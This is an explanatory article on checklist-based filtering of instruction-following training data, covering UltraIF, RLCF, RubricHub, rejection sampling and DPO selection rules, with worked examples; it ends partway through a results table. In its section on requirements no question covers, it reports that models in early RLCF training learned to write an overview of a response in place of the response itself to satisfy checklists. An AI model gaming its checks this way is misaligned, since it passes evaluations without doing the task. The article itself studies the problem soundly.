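# Filtering Training Responses with Per-Constraint Verification Questions: Effects on Rejection Sampling and Preference Learning

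## What is a verification-question filter, and what kind of training does it feed?

A verification-question filter cleans the data used to train a language model to follow instructions. An instruction usually places several requirements, or constraints, on the response, such as a length, a tone or a topic. The filter attaches a yes/no verification question to each constraint, and a language model acting as judge answers those questions about each response. Developers train the model to imitate the responses that pass, and either discard those that fail or use them as examples of what to avoid. They filter because they increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and a fluent-looking response can still miss a requirement.

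### One instruction through the pipeline

In *UltraIF*, An, Sheng and colleagues (2025) illustrate the start of the process with the instruction "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books." They prompt a language model to extract the instruction's constraints. One is the tone, and removing it leaves the simpler instruction "Recommend me ten Chinese books." The number ten and the restriction to Chinese books are also constraints. The model then writes a question for each constraint, such as "Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?" Similarly, the other questions would be whether the response recommends exactly ten books and whether all of them are Chinese. The full set of questions for one instruction is its checklist.

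Next, a model writes several responses to the full instruction. Because sampling involves chance, these candidate responses differ from one another. Suppose there are four, and the judge answers as follows (the candidates are invented for illustration):

| Candidate response | Shakespeare's tone? | Exactly ten books? | All Chinese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Chinese novels, in mock-Elizabethan English | yes | yes | yes |
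| The same manner, but the list stops at nine | yes | no | yes |
| Ten Chinese novels, in plain modern English | no | yes | yes |
| Mock-Elizabethan, but with Pearl Buck's *The Good Earth* on the list | yes | yes | no |

The all-pass rule keeps a response only if the judge answers yes to every question, so here it keeps only the complete mock-Elizabethan list. That response and the instruction become a training example. Failed responses can still be used in preference pairs, which consist of a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. Here, the mock-Elizabethan list that passed would be the chosen response and the plain-English list the rejected one.

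This checklist has no question about whether the books are worth reading. The filter tests only the constraints that somebody wrote a question for, so a dull or careless response can pass.

### Rejection sampling and its namesake in statistics

Researchers call this loop of sampling, testing and training on what passes "rejection sampling". Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. In Lambert's standard version, the test is a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score responses. Developers sample perhaps 10 to 30 candidates per prompt and fine-tune the model on those with the best scores. The method remains in large-scale use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical-world agents, reports drawing four candidates per query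 and having about a million examples left after filtering.

When a checklist under the all-pass rule replaces the reward model, every candidate for a prompt can be rejected. A reward model ranks the candidates, so one always comes first, however bad they all are.

Statisticians had the name first. Their problem is to draw samples from a target distribution $Q$ that is hard to sample directly. They draw from an easier distribution $P$ instead, and accept each draw $y$ with probability

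$$\frac{Q(y)}{M \cdot P(y)},$$

where the constant $M$ is large enough that the ratio never exceeds one. The accepted draws then follow $Q$ exactly.

A checklist filter is a special case of this scheme. Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the generating model's distribution over responses to a prompt $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that a response passes. The target is this distribution restricted to passing responses, which is $P(y \mid x)/p(x)$ for passing responses and zero for failing ones. With $M = 1/p(x)$, the acceptance probability is one for every pass and zero for every failure, which matches the filter's rule. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) reaches a similar result for mathematics problems, where the statistical rule nearly reduces to keeping the responses with the correct answer.

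For a single prompt, the statistical and language-model uses of "rejection sampling" agree, at least if passing is defined by the judge's verdicts. They differ in when sampling stops. A statistician keeps drawing until there are enough acceptances, so if one response in twenty passes, each acceptance takes twenty draws on average. Language-model pipelines commonly draw the same number of candidates for every prompt, however many pass. The mathematics paper notes that this tilts the accepted data toward easier prompts, because more of their responses pass.

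Picking the highest-scoring responses departs further from statistical rejection sampling, because the distribution of the winning responses changes with the number of candidates. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) restores the accept-or-reject step. It draws 64 responses and selects 8 by the statistical rule, partly to avoid the bias toward high rewards that a tournament among all 64 would introduce. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) uses the term "pseudo-rejection sampling" for methods that follow the general procedure without meeting its conditions, often because they lack an upper bound $M$.

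### What the surviving responses train

The simplest use of a surviving response is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce it. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, and $y_c$ for the response the filter kept. Training then lowers this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\right]$$

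The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model generates one at a time. Training lowers the loss by making each token of the kept response more likely given the tokens before it, and the loss does not include failed responses.

SFT is stable because it leaves out the bad responses. Training could instead include them with a negative weight to make them less likely, but *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains why this is risky. A log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so an objective that rewards lowering the log-probability of bad responses has no maximum, and training on it can wreck the model.

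Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a controlled way of putting them back in. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed a loss that tracks how far training has moved each response from its starting probability. Call that movement the shift:

$$s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The shift is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. With $y_c$ as the chosen response and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the loss is

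$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(y_c) - s_\theta(y_r)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is called the margin. It is the chosen response's shift minus the rejected response's shift, with the difference multiplied by $\beta$. The function $\sigma$ maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the margin, and the loss falls as that number rises. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to its reference model. An and colleagues set it to 0.1.

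At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each pair's effect on the model's update is proportional to a weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at one half. When the margin reaches 2, the loss is about 0.13 and the weight is about 0.12, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have less and less effect on training. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

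The need for a rejected response goes back to how they derived the loss. They start from a standard goal of preference training: earn a high reward $r(x, y)$ without straying far from the reference model. The best policy for that goal satisfies

$$r(x, y) = \beta\, s^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $s^*(y)$ is that policy's own shift from the reference model and $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But the derivation also assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. With a single response there is nothing to subtract. This is also why the two halves of a preference pair have to share a prompt.

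In the Shakespeare example, the surviving response and the plain-English list both name ten Chinese novels and differ mostly in tone. SFT on the surviving response makes all of its features more likely, including its tone, titles, length, and any odd habits of the model that wrote it. DPO on the pair targets the difference between the two responses more. This is the intuitive reason to use pairs, although real candidates rarely differ in only one respect.

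DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and that margin can widen while the probabilities of both fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster. Lambert describes this as a core issue with DPO whose practical effect is not well understood. An and colleagues ran into a similar problem in their third round of DPO and used a different loss for that round.

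### Where the questions came from

Verification questions began as a way to grade models. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) assembled 500 instructions and broke them into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction, which has eight questions, asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each starting with the customer's number, followed by a two-sentence summary. If any review is two sentences long, the answer to the question about review length is no.

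They objected that the usual grade from 1 to 5 doesn't show the reasons behind it, and that graders struggle to agree when a response meets only part of an instruction. Human annotators did agree more on the separate questions than on overall grades, particularly for the harder instructions. A model's score on the benchmark is the share of all questions that get a yes. A set of hotel reviews that meets seven of eight requirements therefore gets credit for seven on the benchmark, while a training filter under the all-pass rule would discard it.

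Other evaluation work from 2024 extended the idea. TICK used a language model to write the checklist, whereas InFoBench had relied on human experts. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, by Wen, Ke and colleagues, included instructions that branch, such as one that asks for a painting to be treated differently depending on whether it shows an animal. For some of its questions, a yes counts only if the questions they depend on also got a yes.

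Filters for training data at first checked constraints with code instead. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AutoIF, which they first circulated in 2024. If an instruction asks for an answer under 20 characters, a few lines of Python can determine that "Yes." passes and "Yes, I'm familiar with OET." fails. A language model writes these verifier programs and tests for them, and AutoIF discards any instruction that ends up without a working program. It uses passing responses for SFT and pairs of passing and failing responses for DPO, so the whole training side of the method was already in place. But code suits only some constraints. Dong and colleagues give the example of a text in Shakespearean style of no more than 50 tokens, where a short program can count the tokens but can do very little to check the style.

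UltraIF (February 2025) joined the two lines of work. An and colleagues credit InFoBench for the questions and use them where AutoIF used code. They also reverse the Shakespeare decomposition by training a model on many such examples to turn a plain instruction into a harder one and write a verification question for it. Given a request to explain Merkle trees, a data structure used in blockchains, the model adds that the explanation should suit a ten-year-old and writes a question to check whether a ten-year-old could follow it. Their main experiments train a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the direct evidence on these filters comes from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

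Checklists have since spread beyond this use. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, call them a popular approach to evaluation with model judges. Lambert treats rubrics, which are checklists with weighted items, as an established source of reward in reinforcement learning.

### Better responses or different prompts

A filter can change a training set in two ways. It can raise the quality of the responses by keeping the better candidates for each prompt, and it can change the mix of prompts by keeping many responses to some and none to others. People who report that a filter helped often mean that it improved response quality, but their experiment may have changed the prompt mix too.

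Two filters can have the same pass rate, the share of candidates accepted, but different prompt yields, the share of prompts with usable data left after filtering. With 100 prompts and four candidates each, a filter that accepts two candidates on every prompt has a pass rate of 50%, and so does a filter that accepts all four on 50 prompts and none on the other 50. For SFT, the prompt yield is 100% under the first filter and 50% under the second. If the lost prompts were the hard ones, on which the generating model rarely meets all the constraints, the model trains only on things it could already do.

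Ranking by score can also change the mix of prompts. In Lambert's toy example, five prompts have four scored completions each. Choosing the best completion for each prompt keeps all five prompts, but choosing the five best overall keeps two from one prompt and drops another, because its best completion scored only 0.6.

Other filters, at the opposite extreme, barely change the training mix. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), which concerns models that predict what a user will want next, kept a training instance only if at least one of its five reasoning traces was useful. This filter removed only 2 to 3% of the instances and brought little improvement on its own. The gain came from choosing the best of the five traces for each instance, which improved response quality.

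Developers can partly correct a skewed mix after filtering. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which describes a weather-reporting model, keeps at most two successful attempts per question so that repeated successes do not dominate the data. The cap evens out the mix among prompts that still have responses, but it cannot restore a prompt whose responses were all filtered out.

Separating the two effects requires a comparison that holds the prompts fixed. Lambert's companion code includes such a comparison, training one model on the top-scoring completion for each prompt and another on a randomly chosen one. Both training sets cover the same prompts, so a difference between the models reflects the choice of responses. Comparing filtered data with everything the generator produced doesn't guarantee that the prompts match.

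The mix also depends on the training method. SFT needs one passing response per prompt, so it excludes prompts where every candidate fails. DPO needs both a passing and a failing response to the same prompt, so it also excludes prompts where every candidate passes. The lopsided filter above leaves 50 prompts for SFT and none for DPO.

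## How are the verification questions written and answered?

In most pipelines, language models both write and answer the verification questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) requires the questions to be written so that a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. The paper trains a 7-billion-parameter model on checklist scores, using a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF).

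The "if and only if" means that the instruction has to entail every question and the checklist has to be comprehensive. If an acceptable response gets a no, the checklist contains a question that the instruction doesn't justify, and a filter under the all-pass rule discards good data. If an unacceptable response gets a yes on every question, the checklist is missing a question, and the filter keeps bad data.

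The RLCF researchers also want each question to be objective, so that a judge can settle it from the text, and atomic, meaning that it tests one thing. They reason that false positives often do more harm in reinforcement learning than false negatives, and that simple questions are easier to answer correctly. One example in UltraIF, the pipeline of An and colleagues, uses a compound question. A traveller wants suggestions for Okinawa with a focus on nature, food and local culture, and a single question covers all three. If a response recommends beaches and noodle shops but nothing cultural, the judge has to decide whether two out of three counts as a yes, which three separate questions would make unnecessary.

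Some requirements can't meet all of these standards. Counting commas is objective, but judging whether a condolence letter sounds sincere is not. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a framework for rubric-based evaluation, acknowledges that some qualities are hard to assess with yes/no questions.

### Four ways to write the questions

The simplest way is to show a model the instruction and ask for a checklist. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt to have GPT-4o write yes/no questions that cover everything directly relevant and reuse the instruction's wording where possible. GPT-4o wrote about five questions per instruction. The weakness of this method is that the questions can simply repeat the instruction. When a user wants an email rewritten in a more professional manner, the checklist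 includes a question about whether the email keeps a professional tone, and the judge still has to work out what that means.

RLCF's candidate-based method derives its questions from failures. Four Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, each respond to the instruction, so the responses vary in quality. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then reads the responses and lists all the ways a response could fail. Each failure becomes a question with an importance weight from 0 to 100. For the Shakespeare request, a weak model might stop at nine books or slip into modern English halfway down the list. The second failure suggests asking whether the tone lasts to the end, a question the instruction alone might not suggest. The researchers produced checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

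UltraComposer, the model that An and colleagues trained to make instructions harder, adds constraints itself, so it doesn't have to search for them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced about 200,000 training examples by separating constraints from real user instructions. The prompt for that step defines a constraint as the smallest unit of restriction and lists five kinds: content, number, style, format and language. A second prompt turns each constraint into a question, or returns nothing if the supposed constraint is only background detail. UltraComposer, which has 8 billion parameters, learned from these examples to restore a removed constraint and write its question. Developers can run it repeatedly on its own output, adding a question to the checklist each time.

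Each added constraint gets a verification question, but requirements already in the starting instruction get none. One example begins with a request to describe the opening of a horror film in great detail. UltraComposer adds that the scene should read like the work of a gothic horror author, and generates a question about whether the response evokes a dark, eerie and ominous atmosphere. No question checks the level of detail. The generated question also doesn't quite match the added constraint, since a scene can be ominous without resembling gothic prose.

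The most elaborate of the four methods comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, who wrote rubrics for about 110,000 queries in three stages:

1. A model reads the query, a reference response and a set of principles, and writes 3 to 25 weighted criteria. The reference response keeps the criteria close to what a real answer contains.
2. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce such lists, and a further prompt merges them. It combines two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, so a check on spelling stays separate from a check on grammar.
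3. A model compares two responses that already score highly and writes harder criteria that tell them apart. A question about whether code is correct might become one about whether it handles a particular edge case in linear time.

The third stage exists because a rubric can't rank strong responses if they all get full marks. Li and colleagues found that each stage improved their trained model's performance on two medical benchmarks. Harder criteria suit a system that adds up points but work badly with the all-pass rule. Even a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the finished rubrics, so very few of its responses can have met every criterion.

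Some of the harder criteria also have no basis in the query. In one sample, a patient recovering from ankle surgery asks why one foot turns red when it touches the floor. The rubric has 30 criteria, and the last five, which look like products of the third stage, require things the patient didn't ask for. These are the exact terms "dependent rubor" and "vasomotor instability", a heading titled "What to Expect Next", a numbered list of warnings with bold headings, and a closing disclaimer that includes "I am an AI assistant". The five criteria carry 42 of the rubric's 228 points, so a response could miss them all and still score 82%, but the all-pass rule would discard it. According to the prompt for this stage, criteria should be strict and binary and should separate two good responses. Requiring an exact phrase is an easy way to meet those conditions.

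A script can catch many such inventions. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) requires every question to include a verbatim quote from the instruction, and a script rejects any question whose quote isn't there. All 713 questions in its final checklists, which score AI agents rather than training data, passed. The rule would make it hard to justify "dependent rubor", but a model could still attach a real quote to a question that doesn't follow from it. The rule also makes checklists less comprehensive, because there is nothing to quote for an unstated requirement.

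### Direct and candidate-based checklists compared

The RLCF researchers wrote both kinds of checklist for the 500 instructions in InFoBench. GPT-4o rated all of the checklists on the four standards, and the researchers also rated those for 50 of the easier instructions by hand.

| | Direct, by hand | Candidate-based, by hand | Direct, GPT-4o | Candidate-based, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed by the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
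| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better checklist (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

Both the hand ratings and GPT-4o's ratings favour the candidate-based checklists overall. The hand ratings differ mainly on atomicity, where the direct checklists score 68 and the candidate-based ones 90, while GPT-4o rated both as almost perfectly atomic. The two sets of ratings cover different instructions, but that seems unlikely to explain a 30-point gap between them on the direct checklists, and GPT-4o may be poor at noticing compound questions. The researchers describe the trends as consistent, which is true of every measure except comprehensiveness, where the candidate-based checklists score higher by hand but lower with GPT-4o.

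They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on each kind of checklist. On FollowBench, which tests instructions with increasing numbers of constraints, the hard satisfaction rate (the share of responses that meet every constraint) was 71.4% before training, 72.8% after training with direct checklists and 75.3% with candidate-based ones. On InFoBench the two kinds did about equally well, at 84.3 and 84.1, up from 78.1. The results differed again on IFEval, which uses constraints that code can check. On its strict measure, the share of prompts with every constraint met fell from 72.5% to 69.5% with direct checklists and stayed level, at 72.6%, with candidate-based ones.

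The way the questions were written determined whether training helped or hurt on one benchmark but made no difference on another. The researchers suggest that detailed, objective questions matter for learning, and that an instruction-tuned model learns little from questions that repeat the prompt. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and it involves one 7-billion-parameter model whose IFEval scores varied somewhat between runs.

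Zhou and Tan found a different ranking when they used checklists to score responses. They tested 100 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response in each pair is known to be better. Direct checklists scored the better response higher in 75 pairs, and candidate-based ones did so in 70. That difference is too small to show which type is better, and nobody trained a model on these scores. The case for candidate-based questions is therefore reasonable, but it rests on the one training experiment that compared the two types, in which candidate-based questions helped.

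### How the judge answers

The simplest format is a yes or no with a short explanation. In UltraIF, the judge receives the instruction, the response and the whole checklist in one call, and for each question it writes the explanation before the verdict. The judge in RubricHub takes one criterion per call. Under its prompt, a criterion with several parts fails if any part fails, so the Okinawa response that leaves out culture would get a no. But if a criterion introduces examples with "such as" or "including", the response doesn't need all of them.

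In RLCF, the judge instead rates the response from 0 to 100 on one question at a time. The judge is the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote the checklists. It produces 25 ratings per question, with enough randomness that they differ, and the pipeline takes the mean. If the ratings were independent, the random error in their mean would be a fifth of the error in a single rating, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. Averaging doesn't help when the judge misinterprets the question, because most of the 25 ratings then contain the same mistake.

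A mean score carries more information than a yes-or-no verdict, which helps in deciding which of two responses is better. To use it with the all-pass rule, developers would have to choose the lowest score that counts as a yes. The scores may also be less fine-grained than they look, since *Autorubric* reports that judges' ratings tend to cluster at the extremes of graded scales.

The repeated ratings make the judge by far the most expensive part of RLCF. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* gives these times for grading the data on one machine with eight H100 graphics processors:

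| Ratings per question | Hours |
|---|---|
| 3 | 32 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 72 |
| 25 | 92 |

Training a model on the result took about three hours on the same kind of machine, so grading with 25 ratings used roughly thirty times as much machine time as training. Five ratings took less than half the time of 25 and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench. On FollowBench, any number below 25 gave less consistent gains, with clear losses on constraints about content and situation. A judge is more likely to waver on those constraints than on a required format, so it makes sense that they need more ratings.

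A judge can answer each question in a separate call or answer them all in one. The argument for separate calls is the halo effect, known from human raters, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others. A judge that has just praised a response's Shakespearean tone might grade the ninth and tenth books more generously. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three language-model judges both ways on data from seven benchmarks with human labels. Separate calls multiplied the number of requests but raised the cost far less, and the paper's main conclusions about the judges held in both modes. This weakens the case that separate calls are essential, though the study was designed to compare kinds of judge, not to measure the halo effect.

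The same study also tested two decision models, which are classifiers that read a response and a whole rubric and return a probability for each permitted answer, with no written explanation. The language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, and each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. A developer using decision models could therefore afford to check far more candidates per prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the two kinds of judge tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a decision model as a second opinion would help less than one might hope.

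*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge only the response and one criterion, without the original prompt, so each criterion has to be self-contained. For example, the judge can answer "Does the response name exactly ten books?" but not "Does the response give the number requested?", because the requested number is in the prompt.

### Constraints that code can check

Language models are unreliable at counting letters or words, so several pipelines send such questions to a verifier program. RLCF prompts the model to write a program only if the code will check the requirement exactly, and to leave almost everything else to a human expert, though in practice the judge answers those questions. For example, a question about whether a text contains any Arabic gets a program that looks for Arabic characters, but a question about whether a course plan includes two mid-term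 exams and a final gets none, because there are many ways to describe an exam.

Caution in the prompt didn't prevent mistakes. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, one candidate was a jumble of fragments in several languages, yet the code check gave it full marks, while the judge gave it zero. RLCF averages the program's result, counted as 0 or 100, with the judge's score, so the judge can lower a mark that the program set too high. But averaging also reduces the effect of a correct program. A response that breaks a word limit gets 0 from the program but can still get 50 overall if the judge miscounts and gives it 100.

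RubricHub, by contrast, uses code alone for the criteria that code can check. One sample query poses an arithmetic problem and requires at least five placeholders in square brackets, at least two uses of the letter g and no commas. Code checks those three constraints, and the judge decides only whether the response addresses the problem.

Using both programs and a judge seems worthwhile. On FollowBench, RLCF had a hard satisfaction rate of 75.3% with both, 73.8% with the judge alone and 73.6% with programs alone. But when the starting model had no instruction training, the version without programs did better, at 55.3% against 51.7%.

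### Requirements that no question covers

During training, a model can exploit whatever a checklist leaves out. In early RLCF experiments, models sometimes learned to write a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. This could happen with the course plan, where the user wants a 16-week history curriculum with assignments, exams and grading criteria. One question is whether the response specifies the inclusion of two mid-terms and a final. A paragraph saying the course will have these exams would get a yes even if it contained no curriculum.

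The researchers responded by adding one universal criterion to every checklist, at the maximum weight of 100. It requires the response to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and to suit the context in tone. This addition is sensible, but it breaks the researchers' own rules because it combines several tests in one question and none of them is objective. It also doesn't check whether the content is true. The researchers don't compare training with and without it, so its effect is hard to judge.

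Tkachenko and colleagues search for the missing questions instead. In one step, a model writes a response to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric. A reviewer model sees the task and that response, but not the rubric, and lists what a good answer would still need. Another step does the same with deliberately bad responses that might still satisfy the rubric. Each relevant gap becomes a new criterion. A final step removes criteria that an evasive response could satisfy and those that a weak model's responses pass clearly more often than a strong model's.

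They tested the generated rubric by ranking responses with it and with one written by experts, then measuring how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation started at 0.364. Checking that the rubric covered every explicit requirement in the prompt didn't raise it. The two probing steps raised it to 0.395, and pruning raised it to 0.408, which still leaves plenty of disagreement with the experts. The early drafts seem to have captured the stated requirements well enough and missed mostly unstated ones. The tasks came from fields such as finance, law and health, where much of what makes a response good is implicit, so the results may differ for instructions with many explicit constraints.

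### When a checklist improves a judge's ratings

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether a judge always does better with a checklist than without one. They used eight judge models, most of them small, and six ways of generating checklists. In one task the judge picked the better of two responses, and in the other it rated a single response from 1 to 5. They first had each judge repeat its decision ten times without a checklist. Then they tried using the checklist only where the ten decisions were inconsistent.

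This selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method when judges chose between two responses. GPT-4o benefited with all six methods, while four of the eight judges showed no significant benefit with any. Selective use made no significant difference in any combination when judges rated single responses. No method of writing the checklists was best in every case.

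The second result is better evidence about whether checklists help with overall scoring than about whether they can test constraints. It looks more worrying for filtering than the first because a filter also judges responses one at a time. But the judges in that experiment filled in the checklist and then gave an overall rating, whereas a filter uses the checklist answers themselves. The human ratings were also unreliable, with a reported correlation between annotators of only 0.353 on the easier instructions.

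Furuhashi and colleagues removed questions one by one to see whether a 7-billion-parameter judge moved closer to the human ratings or further away. They then read the questions with the largest effects. Among the helpful ones, 57% restated something explicit in the instruction, and another 28% covered something important but unstated. This gives some support to direct prompting, which has been criticized for producing questions that repeat the instruction.

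About 87% of the harmful questions, meaning those that lowered agreement with human ratings, looked valid on inspection, and most of those matched criteria that people had written for the same tasks. Only about 10% were too narrow to capture the quality of the response. The small judge may have answered good questions badly, or the human raters may have overlooked requirements when they gave a single overall mark. The researchers favour the second explanation. In either case, a developer who deleted every harmful question would mostly be deleting legitimate constraints.

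## How do the answers select fine-tuning examples and preference pairs?

For each candidate response, the judge answers every verification question with a yes or no, or with a score. A selection rule then uses these answers to choose the training data. Published pipelines use quite different rules, and they differ most on whether a response that misses a constraint can still be worth training on.

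### Four selection rules

Let $v_i(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ gets a yes on question $i$ and 0 if it gets a no, for a checklist of $n$ questions. The all-pass rule, which UltraIF uses, keeps a response only if

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i(y) = 1.$$

A single no makes the product zero. In a preference pair, the rejected response may have failed one question or all of them.

RubricHub adds up points instead. If question $i$ carries weight $w_i$, a response's score is the share of the available points that it earns:

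$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, v_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Li and colleagues keep the highest-scoring candidate for each query, provided its score exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$y^{+} = \arg\max_{y}\,\{\,S(y) : S(y) > \tau\,\}$$

They sampled six candidates per query from GPT-5.1, set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.6, and discarded any query with no candidate that cleared it. This left 30,000 examples for SFT. They formed no preference pairs because their next training stage used the rubric scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

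Selecting the best candidate works better when there are more to choose from. When Li and colleagues increased the number of candidates per query from 1 to 12, the best candidate's average score rose from 63.45 to 79.51 out of 100. The model trained on those candidates improved from 43.61 to 48.81 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

RLCF selects pairs. It samples only two responses per prompt and gives each one a score $s_i(y)$ from 0 to 100 on every question. The pipeline then looks at the question on which the two responses differ most:

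$$d(y, y') = \max_i \left| s_i(y) - s_i(y') \right|$$

It keeps the 40% of pairs with the largest $d$, on the grounds that responses of similar quality offer little to learn from. In each remaining pair, the response with the higher weighted average score becomes the chosen one, even if it doesn't meet every constraint.

A pair is selected for the score difference on a single question, but the preferred response is chosen by weighted average, and the two measures can favour different responses. Suppose a checklist has one question with weight 20 and another with weight 100. One response scores 100 and 60 on them, and the other scores 10 and 90. The pair is kept because of the 90-point difference on the minor question, but the second response has the higher weighted average, 76.7 against 66.7. DPO then favours the response that nearly failed the minor question. The weights may justify that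 choice, but the pair also teaches the model to neglect the minor constraint.

The last rule comes from an experiment. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, fixed the number of constraints that each half of a pair meets. With $m(y) = \sum_i v_i(y)$ as the number of constraints met, they kept pairs with

$$m(y_c) = c \quad \text{and} \quad m(y_r) = r,$$

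and used no response in more than one pair. This let them change the quality of the rejected response while holding the chosen one constant, or change both and hold the gap $c - r$ constant.

### Four candidates under each rule

Suppose a user asks for a note inviting the neighbours to a street party. It should be under 80 words, sound friendly, give the date and ask everyone to bring a dish. A model writes four candidates (again invented for illustration):

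| Candidate | Under 80 words? | Friendly? | Gives the date? | Asks for a dish? | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, warm and complete | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| B: the same content in 95 words | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| C: short and warm, but with no date | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| D: a long, stiff notice with only the date | no | no | yes | no | 1 |

In the next table, all four questions have equal weight, and for RLCF a yes counts as 100 and a no as 0. The last column shows the results if A also does not mention the dish, so that no candidate meets all four constraints.

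| Rule | Fine-tuning example | Preference pair | If A forgets the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass (UltraIF) | A | A over B, C or D | no example and no pair |
| Best score above 0.6 (RubricHub) | A | none | A, B or C, tied at 0.75 |
| Most different 40% (RLCF) | none | depends on the two responses sampled, e.g. A over D | still possible, e.g. B over D |
| Exactly 4 and 1 constraints met | none | A over D | no pair |
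| Exactly 4 and 3 constraints met | none | A over B, or A over C | no pair |
| Exactly 3 and 1 constraints met | none | B over D, or C over D | A, B or C over D |

The rules mostly agree when A is complete. When A is incomplete, the all-pass rule drops the prompt, while RubricHub's rule keeps it and fine-tunes the model on an incomplete note. RLCF can still use the prompt if it samples D and one of the better notes. If it samples B and C, their averages tie, although real scores are averages of many ratings and would rarely tie exactly.

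Weighting the requirements would change some of these results. A party invitation is useless without a date, so a rubric might give the date 10 points and the other three requirements 5 each. B would then score 0.8 and C exactly 0.6, which doesn't exceed the threshold. The all-pass rule can't make this distinction because it rejects a response for either a few extra words or a missing date.

The rules also allow pairs that teach different things. A and B have the same content but differ in length, so preferring A over B teaches something fairly specific about the word limit. A and D differ in length, tone and content, so that pair gives information about three constraints at once, along with any other differences between a warm note and an official notice.

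### Does the chosen response have to be flawless?

To find out which preference pairs work best, Kim and colleagues built a dataset in which they could measure quality exactly. They defined 23 constraints that code can check, such as capitalising every vowel, including exactly seven parentheses or ending with a one-sentence summary marked "TL;DR". They then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to combine four, five or six compatible constraints with ordinary writing tasks. In one prompt, the task is to write a study guide on the American Revolution whose eighth sentence is in capitals. This produced about 48,000 prompts, divided almost equally among the three constraint counts.

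Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and verifier programs counted the constraints that each response met. Kim and colleagues trained the same model with DPO for one pass through each set of pairs. When they compared gaps, they kept the numbers of pairs and distinct prompts equal. They tested the trained models on IFEval and on new prompts that combined four, five or six of IFEval's constraints. The training constraints differed from IFEval's, so any gain had to come from a more general improvement in following instructions.

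For training prompts with four constraints, these were the percentages of test responses that met every constraint:

| Constraints met by chosen and rejected response | Gap | IFEval | New four-constraint prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 3 | 79.24 | 37.49 |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 79.04 | 39.45 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 77.44 | 37.69 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 | 78.66 | 38.47 |
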